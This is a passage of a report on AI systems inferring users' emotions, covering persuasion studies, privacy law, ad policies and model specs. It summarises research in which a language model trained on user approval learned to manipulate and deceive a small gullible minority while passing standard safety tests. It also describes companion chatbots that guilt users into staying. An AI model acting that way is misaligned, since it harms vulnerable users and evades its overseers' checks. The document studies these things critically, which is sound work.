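To isolate the effect of knowing a person's mood, researchers would have to change only what the model knows about that person's current feelings. The closest experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), used physiological signals instead of text. In it, 24 people wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions they held. The model received these measurements in half of the conversations.

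In the two conversations participants held before learning that the chatbot could use their signals, they rated the version with the measurements 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the version without them 2.33. Across all the conversations with a clear opposing side, participants moved toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them. Few participants could have guessed why, and one who knew about the sensing said they couldn't tell how the chatbot was using it.

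These are large effects, but knowledge of the person's state may not have caused them. The model that received the measurements was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt its reply, while the other model received neither the measurements nor the instructions. Those instructions could have changed the argument even if the measurements were useless. The model with measurements wrote more assertively, with question marks in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% of the other model's. Wei and colleagues note that each conversation was about a different topic, and they didn't test whether the model inferred anyone's emotion correctly.

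A simple and useful control would be to give both models the same instructions, but give one the participant's own measurements, such as heart rate, and the other a stranger's. If the stranger's measurements worked just as well, the advantage would not come from inferring the participant's feelings.

Other 2026 experiments vary different factors. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) personalizes an AI's advice using demographics, values and personality. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varies the chatbot's warmth and whether it refers to the person's background. *Tailored to you* (2026) compares a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations with one that has survey answers and one that starts fresh each time. The remembered conversations might include the person's feelings, but they would also include much else.

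No experiment found so far varied only the information a model had about a person's current mood. Researchers could ask people to rate their mood just before a conversation, then give the model the correct rating, someone else's rating or none. They would need to measure what people do, such as whether they spend a bonus, and ask later whether they regret it. If correct ratings helped the model influence people, a second experiment could replace them with the model's own inferences from stated feelings, described events or style alone.

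Such an experiment would need many participants. If knowing someone's mood adds as little to persuasion as other personal information did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, an experiment with 24 people would have almost no chance of detecting the effect.

### Learning from people's reactions

There is good evidence that a system can learn to persuade people in general by training on real people's reactions. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and this model picked the most promising one. This made open-source chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive, partly by favoring replies with more factual claims. The gain for commercial chatbots was only 0.63 points.

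A more alarming possibility is that a model learns which people to manipulate. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small Llama model on approval from simulated users. In each round, the Llama model talked to users played by another language model, which rated the replies thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, training made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.

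In the therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs. Most of them rewarded responsible advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. A description at the start of each conversation implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else responsible advice.

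The usual safety tests for toxicity and sycophancy didn't catch this behavior. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Adding ordinary safety training to every round did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in another it led the model to manipulate users more subtly, by talking them out of making a booking instead of lying that a failed booking had succeeded.

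The model chose its targets from descriptions of their character traits, not their moods. Williams and colleagues report that the descriptions didn't have to say the user was gullible, but they still had to differ between gullible users and the others. A language model wrote the descriptions to include that difference, and real messages might not contain such a cue.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 users are manipulable, and I-talk is as good at identifying them as it is at identifying depression. A cutoff that picks out 10% of other users would then pick out about 14% of the manipulable ones, so the model would target about 3 manipulable users and 98 others. If those 98 disapprove of the model's encouragement, training on approval will discourage the tactic. Training will reward it only if the cue is accurate enough or the wrongly targeted users don't mind.

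The simulation also doesn't show how many real people would reward harmful advice, or whether they would keep doing so after suffering the consequences. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because deploying such models to them could be harmful. They argue that a model could learn to target people who reward harmful advice even if they were a very small minority, which is plausible if the model has good information about who they are, for example from its memory of earlier chats.

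### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Some commercial chatbots already use emotional pressure. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), examined how companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT play a person chatting with each app. After the app's fourth reply, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 1,200 responses, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

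The chatbot's tactics included implying that it would be hurt if the user left, pressing the user to answer more questions, and carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

None of these tactics requires the app to detect how the user feels. The researchers chose each farewell at random from a prepared list, and the examples they give express no particular mood. The goodbye alone was enough to prompt the pressure. A chatbot that always asks one more question will sometimes pressure a lonely person at a vulnerable moment without having detected the loneliness.

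The apps could still have adapted to something earlier in the chat. Researchers could test this by sending the same farewell after a cheerful conversation and after a lonely one, then comparing the responses. If the app pleaded with lonely users more or tried harder to make them feel guilty, it would be using their mood. A company that trained its chatbot to maximize the time people spend with it might produce that difference without intending to.

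### When knowing the mood helps the user

A model that can't recognize distress also gives poor advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) notes growing reports of people who quit their jobs, took out loans or emigrated because they trusted a model's advice too much. People often seek confirmation for such plans while they are upset and already committed. A model that notices this can suggest waiting a day or talking to someone first. This helps only if the model doesn't also soften its criticism, which models tend to do with distressed users.

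In these cases, the feeling changes what good advice is. Someone short of money has a reason to take the refund instead of the voucher, and someone too anxious to think has a reason not to sign anything today. In one small example, GPT-5.4-mini protected a customer by using what they had disclosed to advise against buying the seat selection.

Persuasion can also be good for people. *Never say never* studies messages in which ChatGPT tries to persuade patients to attend physiotherapy, and a similar system could encourage someone with chest pains to see a doctor. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, such encouragement is rational persuasion if the model is open about its aim and gives relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can think over. Frightening the patient with exaggerated risks would be manipulation even if it got them to the clinic.

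The evidence that tailoring a message to someone's mood makes it more persuasive is equally weak for good and bad purposes. If tailoring adds little to a political argument, it may also add little to an argument for seeing a doctor. A stronger reason for a model to notice feelings is that they help it decide what to recommend. The feelings users state or describe are usually enough for that, and the model can ask when it is unsure.

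Customers and regulators usually see only the conversation, so it is hard for them to tell help from exploitation. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish replies that exploit a customer's situation from other sales talk. The classifiers were 79% accurate when given only the reply and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. On replies from open-source models, they missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to customers in difficulty, but only 8% to 16% of those to other customers. The researchers suggest this is because replies that comfort a worried customer use many of the same words as replies that exploit the worry.

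## What happens to privacy when feelings can be inferred from ordinary text?

People lose some control over what others know about them, because a company can infer feelings they never chose to share, and they may never see what it inferred. EU data protection law restricts such inferences when they concern health, but the EU's newer ban on inferring emotions at work apparently doesn't cover plain text. In the United States, protection depends heavily on which state a person lives in.

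### Why an inference differs from a disclosure

Someone who tells an assistant "I'm really anxious about this job" knows what they revealed and can leave it out next time. If a system instead infers from a user's second message about a cover letter that they are under strain, the user doesn't know the inference exists. They can't correct it or connect it to what follows, such as gentler criticism or an ad for a loan.

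Style is also harder to withhold than a fact such as a layoff, because few people monitor their pronouns. A system might even infer a condition before the person knows they have it, which leaves them no chance to decide whether to disclose it. *Facebook Language Predicts Depression in Medical Records* (Eichstaedt et al., 2018) analyzed posts that consenting patients had written before a doctor first recorded a diagnosis of depression. The posts predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of about 0.69.

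Inferring someone's emotional state can harm them whether or not the inference is correct. An employer that correctly infers an employee's depression might deny them a promotion. An employer that wrongly infers it might do the same to a healthy employee, who would have no reason to suspect why. Cues such as pronouns are so weak that most of the flagged employees would be healthy. A more accurate system would spare many of them but expose more of the employees who are depressed, so accuracy alone can't solve the problem.

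Inference can also affect people who never used the assistant. For example, a user might paste in an angry email that their sister wrote only to them.

### A cover letter and a loan

The sister might object even though her email was no secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information flows the way people expect in a given setting. Judging a flow involves asking who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

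Suppose the cover-letter writer mentions having been laid off in March, and the company behind the assistant infers that they are desperate for money and shows them an ad for an expensive loan.

| | What the writer expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| About whom | The writer | The writer |
| Sender | The writer | The company's inference system |
| Recipient | The assistant | The system that selects ads |
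| Information | A layoff and a draft letter | A guess that the writer is desperate |
| Terms | Use it to improve the letter | Use it to sell a loan |

Only the first row stays the same. A human career adviser might also notice that a client seemed desperate, but the client wouldn't expect the adviser to tell a lender. The ad therefore violates privacy on Nissenbaum's account, at least at first sight, even if the lender never learns the writer's name.

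A new flow of information can still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. If the assistant used the same guess to keep its answer short and clear, the writer would get a better letter, which the loan ad does not help with.

The theory is harder to apply to chatbots than to career advisers, because a chatbot has no single setting. The same person might use it as an editor and later as a confidant. Users would also come to expect mood-based ads if chatbots showed them for long enough. Nissenbaum's test of purposes is meant to prevent a practice from becoming acceptable just because people are used to it, but people may disagree about the purpose of a free chatbot that depends on advertising.

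### The frustration log in Claude Code

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 512,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its AI coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, developers found a feature that appears to scan users' prompts for profanity, insults and complaints such as "so frustrating". A PCWorld article reposted on longform.social also lists "wtf", "horrible", "awful" and "this sucks".

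When the code found a match, it recorded that the user had been negative. According to the developer Rahat Chowdhury, quoted by Futurism, the program sent this record, "is_negative: true", to Anthropic's analytics without changing its own behavior.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who published an analysis of the leak, thought the log was a "product health metric" that Anthropic could use to see whether frustration rose or fell between releases. Kim told Scientific American that matching words costs almost nothing, whereas running a language model on every prompt to detect frustration would be expensive.

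This reading is plausible, but Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment. The leaked code ran on users' own computers, so it couldn't show how long Anthropic kept the records, who could see them, or whether anyone combined them with other information. The leak also didn't include the code for Claude's web and desktop apps. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic confirmed the leak, attributed it to human error, and said it exposed no customer data.

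Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that how simple such a signal is and how a company uses it are separate questions. A company can collect information for one purpose and later use it for another. A count of swear words that helps engineers find a faulty release could, in principle, also help a sales team find customers who are about to leave.

### A word list compared with a stored inference

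A word list has some advantages for privacy. Anyone who has the code can see what triggers it, and the same message always gives the same result. The record contains very little, and a user who knows the list can avoid its words.

It is also a crude measure of mood. "Fix this awful function" contains a listed word, although the complaint is about the code. Neither cover-letter message contains any of the reported words, so the program would treat both writers alike.

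A language model might combine several conversations into a note such as "the user is anxious about money" and save it in memory. The note could then lead the model to soften its criticism in later conversations, as similar sentences did in Li and colleagues' experiments. The user might be able to read and delete the note, but would struggle to work out which of their words had produced it.

A stored note can also make a temporary feeling look like a lasting trait. Someone who was anxious in March, just after losing a job, may be fine by November, but the assistant will still treat them as an anxious person unless something updates the note. Even yes-or-no flags could have this effect if a company kept them with names and times, since a few hundred of them would form a record of someone's bad days at work.

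### Advertising before and after chatbots

In May 2017, *The Australian* reported that two Facebook executives in Australia had told advertisers, in a confidential document, that the company could determine when young people, some only 14, felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that the analysis was based on anonymous, aggregated data and had never been used to target ads. It also acknowledged that the research had not gone through its usual review.

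Aggregating data reduces the privacy problem, but the data can still be used to exploit people. The document reportedly also described how young people's moods changed over the week. An advertiser who knows that teenagers tend to lack confidence on Mondays can buy ads for that day without knowing anything about a particular teenager.

Chatbots give advertising platforms a more direct source of information about users. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize ads and other content in most regions. Its example was a user who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots. MacRumors (2025) reported that users can limit ads on particular topics but can't opt out of having their AI conversations used. 日本時事新聞's *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる* (2026), an account of a Japanese government review, reports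 that the practice continues for adults.

Meta excludes conversations about topics such as health, religion and political views from ad targeting. Moods aren't on its list. A conversation about depression would presumably count as health, but it's less clear whether the exclusion applies when a user tells Meta AI that they have been lonely since moving to a new city.

The exclusion also applies only to ads. According to Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company still personalizes features and content using specially protected information that people "choose to provide." A health condition mentioned in a chat could therefore affect which videos someone sees. The wording leaves unclear how Meta treats sensitive facts that it infers but users never provided.

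*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Meta would begin using people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalize its AI's replies. Users can turn off this personalization, but Meta still collects the data.

OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 and shows them to adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the company chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and, if personalization is on, may also use past chats and memory. Users can turn personalization off. Advertisers don't see conversations and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

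OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) are much more specific than Meta's rules about feelings. They bar ads from conversations that involve significant mental health distress, emotional dependence on ChatGPT, or a real person's vulnerability. Examples include grief, loneliness and serious financial hardship. OpenAI considers whether the user discloses a sensitive situation and whether it is central to the conversation. A passing reference doesn't necessarily count, so the cover-letter writer's layoff might not keep ads away.

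To follow this policy and avoid exploiting vulnerable users, OpenAI has to detect that they are vulnerable. Because the policy concerns where an ad appears, it doesn't by itself stop a distressed conversation from influencing an ad shown beside a later, cheerful one. OpenAI refers to "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience", which is too vague to tell whether an inferred mood could be one of them.

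### Inferred moods and health data in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identifiable person. This includes a note about a user's mood stored with their account, whether the user stated the mood or a model guessed it. The company needs a legal basis for keeping the note, and the user can demand that the company stop using it for direct marketing.

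Article 9 adds a stricter rule for special categories of data, including data about physical or mental health. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A record of a diagnosis clearly falls under this rule. Whether an inference does too depends on three decisions of the EU's Court of Justice.

In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organization objected to a law that required parts of officials' declarations of interests to be published online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that publishing that name counts as processing special category data, because readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

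The court went further in a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), holding that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024, it ruled in C-21/23 that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else, because a probable link to the customer's health is enough.

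Together, these decisions strongly suggest that a stored note reading "probably depressed" is health data even if it is wrong. They don't settle whether "seems stressed today" is also health data, since an ordinary bad mood reveals little about anyone's health. If every text from which someone could infer depression were health data, Article 9 would cover almost all personal writing. A workable rule might be that text counts as health data only once a company draws the inference. But the court referred to what data can indirectly reveal, which may cover text even if no one has made the inference.

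The EU's Digital Services Act bans social networks and other online platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with special category data, even if those people consent. An ad aimed at users whom Facebook had inferred to be depressed would therefore be illegal in the EU, but it is much less clear whether an ad aimed at users who had a bad day would be.

On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced EU governments' common position on changes to the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the current rules remain in force.

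### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data (data about a person's physical or behavioral characteristics, such as their face or voice), but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses such data. In guidelines from 2025, the European Commission concluded that the ban should also apply only to systems that use biometric data.

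| What the system analyzes | Banned at work, in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| An employee's face or voice | Yes |
| How an employee types | Yes |
| The content of written text | No |
| A customer's voice during a call | No |

The EU AI Act bars employers from inferring stress from the rhythm of an employee's typing, but apparently not from the words. Employers can't get around the ban on analyzing typing rhythm by calling the purpose medical, because the European Commission excludes burnout and depression detection at work from the medical exception.

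The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a system that determines the tone of an article, which is quite different from monitoring an employee's messages. The law firm CMS still summarizes the guidelines as excluding emotion inference from written text in general.

Writing style might count as biometric data under the Act, whose definition includes behavioral characteristics and, unlike the GDPR's, doesn't require that they identify a person. Function words can even help identify an author. However, the Commission describes behavioral biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills, which fits typing much better than word choice. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

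The reasons for the ban apply to text as well. The Act's preamble cites limited reliability, differences between cultures and the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Rai and colleagues found that I-talk tracked depression in White but not Black Facebook users, which is the kind of problem the preamble describes.

A 2026 amendment didn't extend the ban to text. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two bans that apply from December 2. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the new bans concern sexual deepfakes.

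Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act has also required organizations to notify people when they use emotion recognition systems on them, the National Law Review reports. Stricter duties for these systems, which the Act classes as high-risk, begin in December 2027, according to Paul, Weiss. Both rules cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so a chatbot that infers a mood from text alone probably doesn't have to tell the user under either rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the Act's bans may still be illegal under the GDPR.

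An AI company's own terms can be stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bar customers from using its services to infer individuals' emotions at work or in education, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. The rule isn't limited to biometric data, so it would cover an employer that used GPT-6 to look for stress in staff emails. OpenAI can cut off an employer that breaks the rule, but employees can't rely on the rule as they could on a law.

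### The EU's bans on manipulation

The AI Act has two further bans that don't depend on biometric data. One covers deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system distorts people's behavior and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to do so.

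Jiang and colleagues' simulated customers illustrate the limits of this ban. A model that used a customer's lack of money to get them to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund would be exploiting an economic situation, which the ban covers. Exploiting the customer's anxiety would not fall under it, because a passing mood isn't on the list, although lasting depression might count as a disability. The ban on manipulative techniques could cover the anxious customer, but a regulator would still have to show that losing $270 was significant harm. That would be easier if the company did this to the same customers repeatedly, since the Act's preamble recognizes harm that accumulates over time.

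### State laws in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law comparable to the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and EPIC, a privacy organization, has asked it to suspend Meta's use of AI chats for advertising. EPIC argues that Meta launched its AI features in 2023 but disclosed this use only in October 2025.

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including their "psychological trends". The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask a company for their data are entitled to the inferences it has drawn about them, including those it generated internally. California has also protected neural data, such as recordings of brain activity, since 2025. But the definition excludes anything inferred from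 non-neural information, so a mood inferred from a message doesn't count as neural data.

Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closest to addressing the problem directly. Its definition of health data includes mental health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. A company generally needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the service the person requested, and people can sue over violations. The law would probably cover an inference that someone is depressed, but it is doubtful that it would cover an inference that they are merely irritable.

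Other states restrict particular uses. A 2025 Illinois law bars licensed therapists from letting AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states, with no exception for text. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 prohibits AI systems designed to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, which is much narrower than a ban on manipulation in general. Some states also require chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, so one law may require the kind of inference that a privacy law restricts.

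### What people think of emotion inference

Surveys suggest that many people dislike having their emotions inferred, especially when the result is tied to their identity. Andrew McStay's *Emotional AI, Soft Biometrics and the Surveillance of Emotional Life* (2020) describes a survey of about 2,000 UK adults that asked about several uses of emotion detection, including analysis of social media posts. About half objected to emotion detection in any form. Just under a third accepted it if it didn't identify them, and fewer than one in ten accepted it if it did.

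Nazanin Andalibi and Justin Buss interviewed 13 American social media users for *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media* (2020). Many found emotion recognition invasive or scary and associated it with a loss of control. For *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (2023), Shanley Corvite, Kat Roemmich, Tillie Rosenberg and Andalibi surveyed 395 American adults about employers' use of emotion AI. About half raised concerns about privacy, and about a third worried that an employer would believe an incorrect inference.

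These results are weak evidence about chatbots. McStay's survey dates from 2015, and people who ask an assistant for comfort may want it to notice how they feel. Opposition also depends on the purpose. PPC Land reports that 66% of Meta users in a survey for the privacy group noyb opposed the use of their data for AI training, but the survey didn't cover emotions. A better survey would describe one inference, such as guessing stress from an editing request, and vary only what the company does with it.

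### Reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people too little control over what companies conclude about them. They propose a new right for "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that are hard to verify, that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and that a company uses for important decisions. Before using one, the company would have to justify three things:

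1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for its purpose;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could challenge the inference afterwards.

An employer that used pronoun use to flag depressed staff would fail the third requirement, because most of the flags would be wrong. The other two requirements matter more as models improve. A company that learned of a customer's anxiety from the customer's own words would have reliable information, but it would still have to explain why anxiety was a relevant reason to recommend the worse option.

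The weakness is that many uses of an inferred mood don't involve an important decision. If an assistant softens its criticism a little in each of a thousand conversations, perhaps no single reply would be serious enough for the right to apply. Someone also has to decide which inferences are reasonable, and a company that makes thousands of inferences per user could produce justifications faster than a regulator could check them.

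### Access to inferred profiles

Letting people see what a company has inferred about them would help them correct mistakes. Europeans and Californians already have some right to see these inferences. But Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that the EU's Court of Justice has sometimes interpreted the European right narrowly. In a 2014 case about asylum applications, it held that applicants could get the personal data in an official's legal analysis but not the analysis itself.

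Letting users see inferences about their feelings works best when the inferences are saved as notes, which a company can show them and delete. It works poorly for an inference that exists only in a model's activations while the model writes a reply, because the company might have to write the inference down to show it, creating a record the user may not want. As a compromise, the company could show users every inference that the system stores or passes to another system, along with the messages it came from.

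### Limits on storage

A simpler rule would let an assistant use a feeling it infers in the current conversation but not store it. The cover-letter writer could then get a patient answer without the company recording them as anxious. This would also prevent most of the harm from reuse that worries Bogen, since a company can't repurpose data it has deleted.

The rule would inconvenience people who want continuity. Someone who told an assistant about a bereavement last week may not want to explain it again. The rule could therefore let the assistant remember what a user states, if the user agrees, but never save a guess based on writing style. Discarding those guesses would lose little of value, because a single message is weak evidence of its writer's mood.

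Deleting a saved note about a user's mood isn't enough if the original messages remain, since a newer model could infer the mood again. Similarly, OpenAI lets users clear the data used for advertising, but doing so leaves their chats in place. A complete limit on storage would have to cover the conversations too, or ban companies from searching old ones for moods.

### Rewriting text before sending it

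Users could also protect themselves with a program that removes emotional cues from a message before it reaches the company. The program would have to run on the user's own device, because otherwise the company that does the rewriting would receive the cues.

Ordinary AI editing offers only partial protection, since Sourati and colleagues' classifiers could still infer personality from the edited text. A program designed for privacy might do better. In *Large Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Robin Staab and colleagues had one model try to infer personal attributes, such as where a writer lived, while another rewrote the text to remove the clues the first model had used. The same method might work for moods, though they tested it on more stable attributes.

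Such a program could easily turn the second cover-letter message into something like the first without changing the request. A sentence about being laid off in March would be harder to handle, because the assistant may need that fact to explain the writer's employment gap.

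## When should an assistant act on an inference about a user's feelings?

An assistant should be more certain of a user's feelings before it acts on them in a more intrusive way. It can soften its tone on little more than a hunch, but it needs strong evidence before it alerts a relative. Developers and lawmakers have concentrated on suicide risk, where what people write about is usually better evidence than how they write it.

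### Seven things an assistant could do

Suppose an assistant infers that the second cover-letter writer is under strain. Its options run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Action | What the assistant might do | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the tone | Answer patiently and briefly | Almost nothing is lost |
| Ask | "Would anything make this easier?" | The writer skips a needless question |
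| Name the inference | "You seem stressed." | The writer feels watched |
| Offer help | Suggest someone to talk to | The writer feels patronized |
| Change the advice | Recommend putting off the application | The writer may miss a job |
| Store the inference | Save a note that the writer is anxious | Later conversations start from a mistake |
| Alert another person | Message the writer's sister | The writer loses privacy, and perhaps a job if word gets round |

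Whether offering help is more intrusive than naming a feeling depends partly on how the assistant does it. For example, putting a crisis line's number at the end of a reply is less intrusive than saying "You seem stressed".

It also matters whether the user can see that the assistant has acted on an inference. If the assistant asks about their mood, the user can correct it by saying "no, just busy", but they can't object to a change in advice that they don't know about. Models already make such changes when they withhold criticism from users described as lonely or distressed, and these are easy to mistake for changes of tone.

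### How sure is sure enough?

Let p be the probability that the user really has the feeling. Acting brings a benefit B if they do and a cost C if they don't. The benefit includes whatever harm the action prevents. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains on average

pB − (1 − p)C,

which is positive when

p > C / (B + C).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published essentially this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease.

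If a needless question does 1 unit of harm and a well-timed one does 10 units of good, the threshold for asking is 1 / 11, or about 9%. If wrongly alerting someone does as much harm as rightly alerting them does good, then C = B and the threshold is 50%. These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured them, and they will differ between users.

In the earlier example, this rule means the assistant should ask everyone, whether or not they are flagged for frequent I-talk. A user's chance of being depressed is 10% before checking for the flag, 13.5% with it, and 9.6% without it (86 of 896), all above the 9% threshold. Anyone who finds asking everyone absurd must think that a needless question does more than a tenth as much harm as a well-timed one does good.

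A cue is useful only if it can change the decision. The I-talk flag helps most when B is nine times C, because the threshold then equals the 10% base rate and, without the flag, asking and not asking are equally good. At that ratio, asking only the flagged users gains 14 × 9 − 90 = 36 units per 1,000 users. A perfect detector would gain 100 × 9 = 900, so even at the most favorable ratio the flag captures 4% of the possible benefit.

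An assistant should also compare an alert with the next gentler action, such as asking the user a question, instead of with doing nothing. Suppose the benefit B and the harm C are both 50 for an alert, and 10 and 1 for a question. Choosing the alert over the question adds 40 to B and 49 to C, which raises the threshold for an alert from 50% to 49/89, or about 55%. The user's answer to the question may also settle what to do next.

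The calculation does not account for the fact that the people who answer needless questions, or whose relatives get needless calls, are not the people whom the action helps. It also treats each decision as separate, though a user who has dismissed the same question five times will probably stop reading it.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't cover. That requires inference, which a new section called "consider context carefully" limits.

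Several of those limits apply directly to feelings, according to German technology writer Patrick Cornelißen's summary, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). GPT should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It shouldn't use information just because it has it, or treat a request made in one situation as a standing preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would have serious consequences, it should state its assumption or ask.

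Preferences that GPT infers from context also can't override explicit instructions. So if the cover-letter writer asks for blunt criticism, GPT shouldn't soften it based on a guess that they are fragile.

OpenAI also adopts contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's standard for privacy. In OpenAI's example, a user told the model about her pregnancy in an earlier conversation, and GPT must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, GPT would have to leave a user's low mood out of a status report to their manager.

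The new Spec also limits how far a model may act on its view of what someone will want later. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage about a user who might regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that inferred that the user was furious could therefore suggest waiting an hour, but shouldn't quietly write a milder email.

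Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples give little guidance in difficult cases because several principles would support the same answers. That criticism seems fair for inferences about feelings. The pregnancy example involves a fact that the user stated, but a hunch that a user is lonely is harder to handle. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also describes care as attending to people's circumstances, and a caring person might mention the hunch.

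OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2025 so that its models would pay closer attention to indirect signals of potential self-harm or suicide. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* explains that an ordinary request, such as a question about the dose of a sleeping pill, can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The company says it wants ChatGPT to connect such signals without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

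Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment than on specific rules. It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It also says that when a life is at risk, Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information, whatever the business deploying Claude has instructed. The constitution tells Claude not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information, and a user's mood is at least as easy to misjudge.

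Anthropic also runs a separate classifier on Claude's consumer app. According to Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users*, the classifier flags conversations about possible suicidal thoughts, including fictional ones, and the app then shows a banner with sources of human support. Many false alarms are acceptable because a novelist who sees the banner by mistake can ignore it.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents prescribe.

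### How often ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first public estimates of how common these conversations are.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15%, explicit signs only | 0.05%, explicit or implicit signs |
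| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares were the same then, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so their sizes can't be added.

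OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like, reviewing them with outside clinicians, and searching its traffic for matches. It called the result an initial analysis that might change materially. The company said it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it published no error rate for the weekly figures. Even a small error rate would matter, because wrongly flagging 0.05% of users would account for a third of the 0.15%.

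The figures are based on what people wrote, so they miss anyone in danger who wrote nothing about it. They also can't show that a flagged person was ill, since someone might be describing a brother's delusion.

Clinicians don't always agree on what a model should do once it has noticed a user's distress. They compared answers from GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o in 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from GPT-5. But across the mental health categories, pairs of experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. The benefit B in the threshold rule is therefore uncertain even when the model has recognized the distress correctly.

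### Alerting parents and trusted contacts

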